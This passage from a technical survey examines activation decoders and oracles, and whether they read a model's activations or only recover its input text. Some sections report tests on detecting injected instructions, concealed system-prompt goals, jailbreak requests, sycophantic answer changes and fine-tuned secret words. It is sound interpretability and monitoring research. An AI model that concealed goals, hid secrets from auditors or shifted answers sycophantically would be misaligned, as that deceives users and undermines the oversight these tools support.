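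The effect is small, but it is evidence that the decoder uses the activation, and a different kind of evidence from accuracy. If the decoder answered from the question alone, changing the activation would not change its answer, and the calculation would give no direction to steer in.

### Existing labels as yes/no questions

Many collections of text already have labels, such as film reviews marked as positive or negative. Karvonen and colleagues turned classification datasets like these into yes/no questions and mixed them with LatentQA data and other tasks. The target model reads a review, the decoder receives activations from that model and a question about whether the review is positive, and the dataset's label supplies the answer. If the dataset has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, the decoder gains nothing by always giving the same answer.

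These labels take little effort to produce and are usually more reliable than a language model's inferences about pirates. Each answer is a single word, so the decoder can't add unsupported details. But nothing is hidden here, so the decoder can often answer by text inversion alone.

The label also reflects an annotator's reading of the text, which can differ from the target model's. If the model mistakes a sarcastic review for praise, the dataset's label is still "negative", so training pushes the decoder to contradict what the activation encodes. The annotator and the model will agree on most reviews, so the problem will rarely arise there. It matters more for properties that models often get wrong, such as who their user is.

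### Checking the label against the model's behaviour

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, address this problem with labels for what a model assumes about its user. At the research organisation Transluce, they built SynthSys, a dataset based on 80 user attributes, such as gender, marital status and exercise frequency. A system prompt reveals the value of one attribute, for example that the user exercises a few times each month. The user then asks a question for which that attribute is relevant, such as how many calories to eat per day. As in activation masking, the decoder receives only the activations from the user's question.

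Choi and colleagues keep a pair only if the target model's replies reflect the attribute. They generate two replies to each pair, and GPT-4.1-mini judges which value, if any, each reply assumes. The judge's average probability for value a is p(a), and the same procedure without the system prompt gives a baseline p₀(a). A pair passes if a is the most probable value and

p(a) > p₀(a) + 0.01

The baseline removes values that the model would have predicted anyway. Suppose a system prompt places the user in the United States and p(a) is 0.800. If the baseline p₀(a) is already 0.795, the pair fails because the system prompt raised the probability by only 0.005.

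About 20% of pairs passed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (78,964 of 399,232), and 26% passed for the 70B model. So in most candidate pairs, the replies didn't clearly show the attribute stated in the system prompt. Some of the questions may have given it little chance to show, and two replies are a small sample. Still, the low pass rate suggests that an unfiltered label can often describe an instruction that has no visible effect on the model.

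Two stronger models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, then checked the surviving pairs again and wrote questions and answers about them. This gave about 490,000 training questions for the 8B model, half of them multiple choice. Huang and colleagues, who also train on SynthSys, still call its labels noisy. But the labels are better supported than those of Pan and colleagues, because each one matches something the target model did.

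SynthSys also avoids a weakness of earlier synthetic data, where the user's wording could reveal the answer. Yida Chen and colleagues had published conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or economic status, along with probes that read these attributes from activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that a simple classifier using only the words and letter sequences in the user's messages scored 0.91 to 0.98 on this dataset, about as well as the probes. In SynthSys, the user questions are written for an attribute in general, not for one of its values. A question about calories contains no hint that the user exercises monthly, so the answer has to come from the system prompt through attention.

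#### Results on new attributes and real conversations

Choi and colleagues trained decoders on 74 attributes and held out six, including gender, age group and religious affiliation. The decoders for the 8B model generalized to the held-out attributes, so they could answer types of questions not seen in training. They did about as well as, or better than, asking the target model an open question about its user.

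A harder test used real chatbot conversations with users who had described themselves in a survey. The decoder matched the gender users gave in the survey 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the gender implied by the model's later writing 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the survey answers did. The survey is therefore the wrong source of labels for a researcher who wants to know what the model believes.

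For the 70B model, the decoder matched the survey on gender 47% of the time, which is poor for an attribute with two common values. Direct questions did worse, at 26% for open questions and 6% for multiple choice. Choi and colleagues note that gender is a sensitive subject for a model to discuss openly.

A label based on behaviour also depends on which behaviour the researcher looks at. When Choi and colleagues asked for a story about the user, the Llama models nearly always made the main character female. Requests for an obituary and a short Wikipedia-style biography worked better, but only for gender and only with the 8B model.

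Filtering improved the decoders' accuracy or left it about the same. Decoders trained on the unfiltered pairs often got worse as training went on. The filter removes both badly written examples and labels the model didn't act on, so this comparison can't show which of the two made the decoders worse.

#### Reading and steering come apart

Choi and colleagues also trained a decoder on the original LatentQA dataset. It was nearly perfect on first-person descriptions that hint at the user's gender, country, occupation or religion, and did better on them than the SynthSys decoders. It did about as well as the SynthSys decoders on real conversations, but significantly worse when used to steer the target model.

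Decoders that took activations from layer 15 and inserted them at layer 0, as Pan and colleagues' decoder does, read attributes well but steered poorly, while decoders connected at every layer could do both well. Accurate answers are therefore weak evidence that a decoder has found the representation that drives the target model's behaviour. A decoder could answer questions about the descriptions accurately by recovering their text, since details such as a mention of kimchi stew reveal the country.

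In another experiment, Choi and colleagues found small groups of neurons that influence which country the model assumes, such as 14 neurons for France. When they changed the activity of these neurons without changing the text, the decoder's answer moved towards France roughly in step with the model's own, even though the decoder had never been trained on such interventions. A decoder that reported only the words of the prompt would have kept its original answer.

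It is uncertain how well synthetic labels prepare a decoder for real users. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1 activations from prompts that explicitly stated user attributes. The probes had a macro-F1 of 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations (macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and counts every value of an attribute equally). Probes trained on natural conversations, with the model's own multiple-choice answers as labels, scored 0.72 and 0.70 respectively.

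Holmov and colleagues did not train a LatentQA decoder, and decoders may be less brittle than probes. Choi and colleagues found that decoders trained on SynthSys outperformed linear probes trained on the same data when both were tested on other kinds of text.

### Recovering whole lists of instructions

A system prompt usually contains more than a single persona or attribute. It may give a task, several format rules and a prohibition, and an attacker may have inserted another instruction. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, train a decoder to list all these instructions. The decoder receives layer 16 activations from the last 128 tokens of the target model's reply and none from the prompt. It also receives no question, so it can't derive an answer from the question's wording.

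The target model, Qwen3.5-9B, also produced the labels by listing the instructions in each of about 280,000 prompts. A human check of 180 listed instructions found 176 correct. Gressel and colleagues first train the decoder to reproduce these lists. They then continue with reinforcement learning, in which another language model judges each list and the reward is

reward = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination rate − length penalty

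Coverage is the share of the true instructions that the list contains, and the hallucination rate is the share of listed items that nothing supports. Suppose a prompt has six instructions, and the decoder lists five items that cover four of them, with one item unsupported. Coverage is 4/6 = 0.667, the hallucination rate is 1/5 = 0.2, and the reward is 0.667 − 0.08 = 0.587. The length penalty is zero because it applies only when the decoder lists fewer than half as many items as the true list, or more than 1.5 times as many.

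The test set has 1,000 prompts. Half are ordinary requests or role and style instructions. The other half contain either an injected instruction, such as one inside an email, or a system prompt with a goal the model must hide from the user. The training data contains neither kind of attack. All the decoders in the table decode activations from Qwen3.5-9B, while GPT-5.5 reads only the text of the reply.

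| Method | Coverage of all instructions | Coverage of injected or concealed instructions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reply text only | 0.590 | 0.546 | 0.000 |
| LatentQA decoder | 0.442 | 0.356 | 0.021 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.536 | 0.448 | 0.006 |
| PRISM before reinforcement learning | 0.691 | 0.672 | 0.037 |
| PRISM | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.020 |

PRISM recovers the most instructions by a wide margin. It is the only decoder trained to write lists of instructions, and this question type is new to the LatentQA decoder and the Activation Oracle. These two often summarised the main task and left out the rest. Both recovered fewer instructions than GPT-5.5 did by reading the reply, but their average rewards are higher than GPT-5.5's 0.361. GPT-5.5 had no hallucinations, so the length penalty must account for the difference between its coverage and its reward.

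The low hallucination rates partly reflect a lenient rule. The judge counts an item as supported if the prompt or reply contains a constraint of the same type, even when the details are wrong. If the prompt set a limit of five paragraphs and the list gives three, the list loses coverage, but the error does not count as a hallucination. The choice of judge matters less than this rule. GPT-5.5, which had no part in the training, rescored the same lists and gave PRISM a coverage of 0.735 and the Activation Oracle 0.503.

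Gressel and colleagues also tested where the recovered information comes from. They kept the replies fixed but blocked attention from the reply to the prompt while recording the activations. Coverage fell from 0.767 to 0.538, slightly below what GPT-5.5 achieved from the text of the replies. Coverage of ordinary requests fell only from 0.977 to 0.930, because the reply usually makes the request obvious, while coverage of concealed goals fell from 0.646 to 0.328. The decoder had never trained on activations recorded this way, which may explain some of the loss. Still, the larger drop on concealed goals suggests that much of what PRISM recovers about them reaches the reply tokens through attention to the prompt, as expected from the masking argument.

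The labels come from the prompt alone, so they don't distinguish the instructions a model follows from those it ignores. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, Qwen3.5-9B complied with none of 1,500 prompts, yet PRISM's coverage of the harmful instructions was 0.615. A monitor that used PRISM's lists could raise the same alarm whether the model refuses an attacker's instruction or carries it out. Gressel and colleagues propose marking each instruction in the training labels as followed, refused or ignored, which would require checking what the target model did.

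## Whether decoders read the activation or recover the input text

The LatentQA, SynthSys and PRISM decoders all learn from labels that describe text the target model received. Much of their accuracy could therefore come from recovering that text. Li and colleagues tested this by giving a decoder's test questions to a model that had the text but no activations, and by asking decoders about facts that appear nowhere in the text.

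### Answering from the text alone

The first test used the six kinds of fact on which Pan and colleagues had compared their decoder with self-patching. In one item, the target model processes a fragment about the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the decoder has to use the activations to complete the phrase "The official currency of x". Li and colleagues trained a decoder on the LatentQA dataset for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then gave an ordinary copy of Llama the same fragments and questions as plain text.

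Both scored 0.64 on average. With Ministral, a model of similar size, the text-only copy did better than the decoder, at 0.68 against 0.61.

So these questions can be answered without any activations, and a good score on them is no evidence of privileged information. But equal scores don't show that the decoder and the text-only model work the same way. The text-only model was given the original words, while the decoder had to extract everything it used from a set of vectors. Text inversion is a plausible explanation only if those vectors contain most of the text.

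### Rebuilding the text first

To check this, Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama as an inverter, using 8.8 million web passages, to reconstruct a passage from all its layer 15 activations. Its reconstructions of the fragments from the fact test, which come from a different source, were almost word for word. They scored 95 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences on which 100 is a perfect match. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructions alone.

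| Fact | Decoder, layer 15 activations | Original text | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

On average, answers based on the reconstructed text are as good as the decoder's, so text inversion could account for most of the decoder's score. The decoder does better on the two questions about athletes, possibly because the scoring only counts a right answer if it appears in the first 20 tokens. An ordinary chat model often takes longer than that to give its answer, while a decoder trained on LatentQA answers briefly.

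The case for text inversion is weaker when the decoder gets only one activation. The best inverter for single activations had a BLEU score of 13. It usually kept the form of a sentence but changed the details. For example, it reconstructed a sentence about a team that had moved into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 as one about a team that had moved to the Emirates Stadium. Answers based on these reconstructions were right for 44% of currencies but only 5% of constellations. A decoder with a single activation probably can't recover the exact text, though it may recover the topic and use that to answer.

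The two-step system in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* also uses a single activation, taken at the end of a text of up to 64 tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target model, an inverter trained only to reproduce the text scored 0.458 on questions about the text's gist and details, compared with 0.475 for a LatentQA decoder and 0.423 for an Activation Oracle. The inverter's score rose to 0.608 after further training that rewarded reconstructions from which a second model could answer such questions.

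This comparison somewhat favours the inverter, because the same model judged the training rewards and the final answers. More than a quarter of the inverter's final reconstructions also consisted largely of repeated phrases. Still, a system that openly performs text inversion can beat the usual decoders on questions about the input text. Because the comparison included no other questions, it can't show whether those decoders also read something else from the activation.

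### Facts that only the target model has learned

Li and colleagues therefore needed facts that the target model had learned and the decoder had not. They built PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 fictional people. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and a copy of Llama learned the facts by training on these texts.

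The dataset comes in three versions. In the original, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, the names and facts are both made up, as with Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

In the test, the target model processes only the sentence "My name is" followed by the name. The decoder receives the resulting activations and a question about one of the six attributes. The text-only model receives the sentence itself and the same question.

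| Version | Decoder, country | Decoder, average of six attributes | Text only, average of six attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Shuffled | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The text never mentions a country, but any language model can infer Pakistan from the name alone, so the score of 0.72 doesn't show that the decoder reads the activation. When the facts no longer fit the names, accuracy drops to almost zero.

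Li and colleagues then compared the decoder's answers for the shuffled target model with the original facts, which that model had never been taught. For countries, 94% matched. The decoder was naming the country that the person's name suggests, even though the target model had learned a different one. This is stronger evidence of text inversion than the equal scores on the fact test, because here reading the target model's knowledge and guessing from the name would give different answers.

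Self-patching scored higher on the shuffled version, with 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games, but most of this apparent success was probably luck. A correct answer at any layer counted here too, and a text-only Llama given as many attempts scored 0.19 on both.

#### What the zeros prove

Li and colleagues take the zeros on the fantasy version to suggest that decoders are limited to their own knowledge of the world. Another possible explanation is that the activations didn't contain the invented facts. The target model had learned these facts, since it could complete sentences about the invented people with an accuracy of 0.50 to 0.92, depending on the attribute. That shows the facts were in its weights, but the model could probably process "My name is Gravos Brixuna" without retrieving his favourite board game.

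The decoder also had to produce words like "Zephyrball", which it had never encountered. Even if the activation encoded the sport, the decoder might not have been able to turn that part of the vector into the right name.

A linear probe could have shown whether the activations contained the facts. If a probe had found the right sport 90% of the time and the decoder never had, the decoder would have missed available information. To check this, Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. They trained probes on 160 people and tested them on the other 40.

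The probes scored between 0.18 and 0.38. Guessing among ten equally common answers would score 0.10, so the probes extracted little information. Each probe had to learn weights for 4,096 dimensions from only 160 activations, one per person. The scores may be low because the probes were limited or because the activations contained little to extract, so they don't set a reliable upper limit on what a decoder could have read.

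#### A decoder that has learned more than the target model

The last experiment avoids this problem because the correct score is known in advance. Li and colleagues trained the decoder on the invented biographies but used an ordinary Llama, which had not been trained on them, as the target model. The Llama's activations couldn't contain the facts, so a decoder that relied only on those activations would score zero.

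The decoder averaged 0.27 across the attributes, with scores from 0.12 to 0.45. It averaged 0.24 in a companion test where the target model had learned the facts too, so taking that knowledge away from the target model did not lower the score. Some correct answers must be lucky guesses, since a decoder that had learned only the list of ten board games would still be right about one time in ten. But no correct answer in the first test can have come from the target model's knowledge of these people.

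An auditor may therefore mistake the decoder's own knowledge for that of the model under examination. The wording of the question can also lead the decoder to a wrong answer. When Li and colleagues added to the New Zealand question that the currency must be the shekel, the decoder answered that it was.

### Answers that the text can't explain

These experiments show that decoders can answer without reading what the target model has added to the input text, but not that they always do. Karvonen and colleagues report that Activation Oracles recover biographical facts that fine-tuning put into a model.

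*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on three copies of the same base model, each of which had learned to conceal a different secret word. All three copies processed the same user message. Their activations were translated by a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a decoder trained so that a second model can rebuild the activation from its text. This decoder had been trained only on the base model, but at 12% to 25% of the positions in the message, it named the secret word of the copy that had produced the activation. Because the message and the decoder were the same each time, only the activations can explain the different answers.

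Secret words may be unusually easy to read from activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) cites work suggesting that such narrow fine-tuning adds a strong, constant vector to the activations. A favourite board game probably leaves a much weaker signal, because the target model uses that information only when someone asks about it.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found another limit to the text-only comparison. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen3-8B received either the text or an NLA's descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost all of 32 wordings of the request.

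The activations evidently encode things about the author that Qwen3-8B fails to state when asked. The text contains this information too, since Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, inferred the same attributes from it far more accurately. A text-only copy of the target model therefore shows only what that model can say about a text, which may be less than the text reveals. Beating such a copy shows that a decoder is useful, but not that the information was missing from the text.

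### Vague and invented answers from released oracles

Jakkli and colleagues tested Karvonen and colleagues' Activation Oracles on tasks closer to what a safety researcher would want. Most of their experiments used Qwen3-32B as the target model and took activations from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Jakkli and colleagues expected text inversion, or recovering the input text, to be a common failure because about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples required the oracle to produce words near the activation's position.

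The oracle's answers were often too vague to check. In a test of 77 questions about 33 pieces of reasoning in mathematics, physics and logic, a language model judged 49.4% of the answers to be generic. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation, which could be said of almost any calculation.

More specific answers were often wrong. While the target model was counting ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle described it as considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". During a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported uncertainty about the number of fish in a pond and, when asked about alternatives, mentioned eggs laid by hens. The BANANA answer was about the right kind of problem, which suggests the oracle recovered the topic and made up the rest.

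#### Tasks where recovering the text doesn't help

In one task, the target model answered an arithmetic problem without any written reasoning, and the oracle tried to predict the answer from the activations. The oracle gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the answer was −8369 or 138. Jakkli and colleagues caution that this fixed preference could be hiding some signal, because they didn't check whether the right number ranked high among the oracle's other candidates.

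In another experiment, the target model solved puzzles that either contained or lacked a necessary piece of information. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", in the reasoning about complete puzzles and inserted them into the reasoning about incomplete ones. The oracle therefore received activations from identical words in two situations. It reported missing information for 59% of the phrases when the puzzle was complete and 57% when it was incomplete. It gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 pairs and never named what was missing.

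The third task concerned sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to suit the user. The researchers chose questions on which a hint about the user's opinion reliably changed Qwen's answer, drawing them from Scruples, a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas. Qwen's chain of thought justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle could barely distinguish these cases from replies without a hint. A probe did better, but the researchers tested it on its training data, so its score is probably too high.

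#### Why did the model change course?

The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to revise its reasoning. Its answers were both correct and specific in about 10% of 2,300 such moments. Excluding cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text left about 5%.

In 15 cases, they then edited the earlier reasoning so that the model revised it for a different reason, but kept the words at the test position the same. In one case, where the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, the original reasoning used an algebraic identity and the edited version checked only the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from mentioning algebraic identities to mentioning doubts about the other digits.

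The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 of the 15 cases. The activations came from the words ". Wait," in both versions of the example, so the oracle must have read information that attention had carried there from earlier text. But in all eight cases, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before the test position, so the oracle may have recovered only nearby text from the activations.

#### Leaving out the activations

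Jakkli and colleagues also tested whether the oracle could detect that Qwen was withholding information about three topics censored in China. They asked it three questions per topic, with and without activations. It detected censorship in five of nine cases with activations and in seven without them. The oracle was trained from Qwen and had learned the censored facts, so it could answer from its own weights. The numbers are small, but a decoder that does just as well without activations is not getting its answers from them. The conference version of this work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that all future evaluations include a comparison without activations.

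The oracle succeeded in one case that neither shortcut explains. The researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" vector to the target model's activations, too little to change its text noticeably. The oracle described the model as contemplating the mysteries of the sea, while a language model given only the text did not detect the change. The oracle also did better on four-option questions about why a model changed course, with 66% correct against 47% for a model given only the words at the test position. There were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

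### How much of the failure is a bias toward "No"?

Bauer and colleagues argue that some near-chance results come from how researchers score yes/no questions. Oracles built from Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. If half the right answers are "Yes", such an oracle has an accuracy of 0.50, even if its preference for "No" is weaker when "Yes" is right.

The preference can be measured as

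score = logit of "Yes" − logit of "No"

The oracle answers "Yes" when the score is above zero. Suppose two sycophantic replies get scores of −1 and −3, and two honest replies get −2 and −5. All four scores are below zero, so the oracle answers "No" every time and is right in two of the four cases.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Here, the sycophantic and honest replies form four pairs. The sycophantic reply scores higher in three of them, since −1 is above both −2 and −5, while −3 is above only −5, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1.

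Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle for Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83 on their own sycophancy task. Rewording the question also changed the AUC less than the accuracy.

This can't explain the sycophancy result of Jakkli and colleagues, because they had already reported an AUC, which was 0.60 when the oracle received activations from the whole reply and 0.55 when it had to predict which of two answers was coming. The oracle was also biased in the opposite direction on their missing-information task, where it reported missing information for most of the complete puzzles.

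The two sycophancy results may differ because of the model, the questions or chance. Jakkli and colleagues used a larger model and only 20 replies, ten of each kind. At that sample size, the AUC of a decoder that guesses has a standard error of about 0.13, so an AUC of 0.60 is compatible with either no signal or a moderate one. An AUC of 0.83 doesn't rule out text inversion, because a sycophantic chain of thought may be worded differently from an honest one.

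There is better evidence that written answers understate what an oracle detects. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on secret words that the target models had learned never to write. Written answers were correct in 17% to 65% of cases, depending on the oracle. Choosing whichever of 20 candidate words the oracle assigned the highest probability raised accuracy for every oracle and more than doubled it for one. In written answers, generic words such as "secret" had taken probability away from the right word.

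This remedy requires a list of candidates, which an auditor often lacks. Without one, the auditor can ask several times and check whether the answers agree. Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers to each secret-word question and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases but raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%. Torrielli and colleagues asked the oracle how confident it was and found no useful signal in the numbers it gave.

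### Questions about reasoning the model has not yet written

Better scoring can reveal a signal, but it doesn't change what the oracle learned to do. Bauer and colleagues therefore replaced the LatentQA questions in the training data with questions about the target model's own reasoning:

1. The target model, Qwen3-8B, writes a chain of thought.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits this text into a prefix and a suffix.
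3. Claude writes a question about the suffix. Its instructions call for a question that is hard to answer from the text of the prefix but plausibly answerable from the activations.
4. The decoder receives activations from the prefix and learns to give the answer.

Suppose the problem is to count the ways to seat five people at a round table. In the prefix, the model multiplies 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gets 120. In the suffix, it corrects this to 24 by dividing by 5, because rotating everyone by one seat doesn't create a new arrangement. "Which number has the model just calculated?" would be a poor question, because "120" is in the prefix. A better question would be "What will the model reconsider next?", and the answer would be that it counted rotated seatings separately.

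Bauer and colleagues call the two requirements targetedness and solvability. Targetedness means that recovering the input text should not be enough to produce the answer, and solvability means that the activations should contain the answer.

### What the new questions changed

To measure the effect, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of 11 tests. Some, such as detecting missing information, sycophancy and upcoming changes of course, come from the experiments of Jakkli and colleagues. In others, the decoder has to give a secret word or the answer the target model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning. The overall score is adjusted for chance. Every decoder in the comparison was trained on 50 million tokens.

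| Training recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original Activation Oracle recipe | 0.244 |
| Only the context prediction text replaced, with text from the target model | 0.274 |
| Only the LatentQA questions replaced, with the new questions | 0.310 |
| Both replaced, five layers of activations and stronger injection | 0.435 |

The new questions brought the largest single improvement, about a third of the total gain. However, they differ from LatentQA in several ways. A newer model wrote them, they concern text that the target model wrote itself, and they ask about what comes next, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. The new questions also resemble AObench more closely than LatentQA does, because many AObench tests also concern a model's reasoning.

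The chance-adjusted score for answer specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Hallucination got worse at first, and Bauer and colleagues suggest this was because the new questions taught the decoder to make more specific claims, which are easier to prove wrong. With the other changes, the hallucination score (higher is better) then rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

The hallucination score averages four tests, and text inversion would help with at least two of them. In one, the decoder must identify the subject of the problem, which any reader of the text would recognise. In another, it must give the numbers in an equation whose activations it receives. A better score may therefore partly reflect an improvement in recovering text.

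Another AObench test gives the decoder activations from the same words in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. Bauer and colleagues report a clear improvement on this test and consider it promising. The test rules out a decoder that reads only the words at the chosen positions, but a decoder that recovers the earlier context would also pass, as the last-digit example shows.

Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal and the gains in ease of use as substantial. The two versions of their work differ on the effect of using multiple layers. The full paper reports a gain of about 0.05 from using five layers, while the conference abstract reports that multiple layers reduced training loss without substantially improving test results.

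They also tried to discourage the shortcut directly with reinforcement learning, rewarding specific answers that changed when the activations came from a different context. Some scores rose and others fell, and they couldn't get a language model to judge reliably which answers were good.

### Does predicting later reasoning escape the shortcut?

The new questions prevent the simplest shortcut, copying the answer from the recovered text, but a decoder can still recover the text and reason from it. In the seating example, a decoder that recovers "round table" and "120" can infer that someone forgot the rotations. It would then answer correctly without having read any sign in the activation that the target model was about to notice the mistake.

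Claude's instructions are meant to exclude questions that can be answered from the prefix alone, but they don't guarantee that it will. Bauer and colleagues themselves warn that language models are not very good at writing or judging questions for decoders. A stricter method would give each question and the prefix to a text-only model and discard the questions it answers correctly. Jakkli and colleagues filtered their results in a similar way, which removed about half of the oracle's correct answers.

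The choice of text-only model matters too. In one test, Bauer and colleagues asked why Qwen3-8B was about to change course and graded the answers from 1 to 5. The original oracle averaged 1.26 with one activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. With activations from about 20 tokens, it matched an ordinary Qwen3-8B that had the full text, and with 50 it did better. But unlike the ordinary Qwen3-8B, the oracle had been trained to answer questions about models.

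A fairer baseline is a model trained on the same questions and answers but given the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues ran this comparison once, early in their project, and the text-only model did about as well as the decoder. They are too unsure of the run to present it as strong evidence, and nobody seems to have repeated it carefully. The comparison tests for text inversion more directly than any AObench score does.

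One reason to expect such a result is that the target model computes its activations from the text with fixed weights, so a copy of the model that has the full text can compute the same activations. The copy therefore has access to everything in the prefix activations that helps to predict the suffix. Neither the activations nor the copy can account for the randomness in how the target model picks each word. If the model could just as easily have accepted 120, the label describes an event that the activations did not determine, and training again rewards a guess.

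A decoder that only matches a trained text-only model could still be useful. Bauer and colleagues point out that a researcher may want to know whether a particular activation contains a piece of information, which can't be determined from the full text. For monitoring, though, reading the text would work just as well.

The same may apply to questions about how a model would have behaved under other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than a method that only read the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. In their own test, which was to determine whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, scores stopped improving early in NLA training. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

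A decoder can no longer answer from the text alone when someone changes the target model's weights or activations. The three copies with different secret words processed the same message, and the small pirate vector barely changed the generated text. In both cases, even a perfect reconstruction of the text would not contain the answer.

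## Labels computed by running experiments on the target model

A researcher can change something inside a model, record what happens, and use the result as a label. For example, if swapping one activation for another changes the target model's answer from "France" to "Italy", the label "the answer changes to Italy" is true of that model, and no annotator had to judge it. Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (a different group from the Li and colleagues who built PersonaQA) train models to predict results like this one in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*.

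The labels come from a procedure T that runs outside the model being trained. T takes the target model M and a question q, runs M as many times as necessary, and returns an answer T(M, q). Training uses the usual cross-entropy loss, with T(M, q) as the target instead of a written answer.

They use three versions of T. One swaps activations and another deletes a hint from a question, so both measure the effect of a known intervention. The third, for SAE features, changes nothing in the model. It searches for words that fit the texts on which a feature is active, so its labels describe a correlation.

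### Describing when a feature is active

The strength of an SAE feature at a token is the dot product of its direction v with the activation h at that token. To test a description of the feature, a second language model, the simulator, reads the description and predicts the feature's strength at every token of a text. The label is the description E whose predictions fit best:

T(M, v) = the E with the highest average correlation between ⟨h, v⟩ and the simulator's prediction from E

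Suppose a feature has strengths of 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 and 1 on the six words of "She flew to Paris on Monday". Given the description "city names", the simulator predicts 10 at "Paris" and 0 elsewhere, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.99 with the actual strengths. Given "days of the week", it predicts 10 at "Monday" and 0 elsewhere, and the correlation is −0.08, so "city names" scores higher.

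Belinda Li and colleagues took existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with machine-written labels, as training data and used the simulator for scoring. Their decoder receives v in place of a word embedding, along with the layer number and a question such as what v means at that layer. The layer number has little effect on the answers, since 75% of the words stayed the same when they gave the decoder a wrong one.

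Even a perfect label of this kind doesn't describe how the feature affects the model's behavior. A feature could be active on every city name without influencing whether the model talks about cities.

### From features to whole activations

The target model in the main experiment was Llama-3.1-8B, with about 131,000 features per layer. Belinda Li and colleagues fine-tuned several models to describe these features and tested them on 1,550 held-out features. They also tested the models on two kinds of vector absent from training: whole activations from web text, and differences between the activations of paired sentences, such as one about Paris and one about Rome.

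In the table, "agreement" is a language model's rating of how closely a description matches the Neuronpedia label. The other columns give the simulator's correlation. All scores are multiplied by 100.

| Source of the description | Held-out features, agreement | Held-out features, simulator | Whole activations, simulator | Activation differences, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
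| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained map | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random map | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| SelfIE (untrained self-patching) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

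The nearest-neighbour method copies the label of the most similar training feature, so it shows how well a decoder could do by memorising. SelfIE had an advantage because its score comes from the best of five attempts with vectors of different lengths.

The agreement column exaggerates the benefit of training because its scores are higher for descriptions that resemble Neuronpedia's, and SelfIE was never trained on those. On the simulator's measure, the target's own decoder scores higher than SelfIE by 8.7 points on held-out features, 6.4 on whole activations and 11.0 on differences. Training on features therefore also helps with other vectors, but the gain over an untrained model is moderate.

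The test on whole activations is also slightly unusual in that it treats the activation as if it were a feature. A description scores well if it predicts which other tokens have similar activations. It could therefore score well by naming the general topic, even if it misses what the model was computing at that one position.

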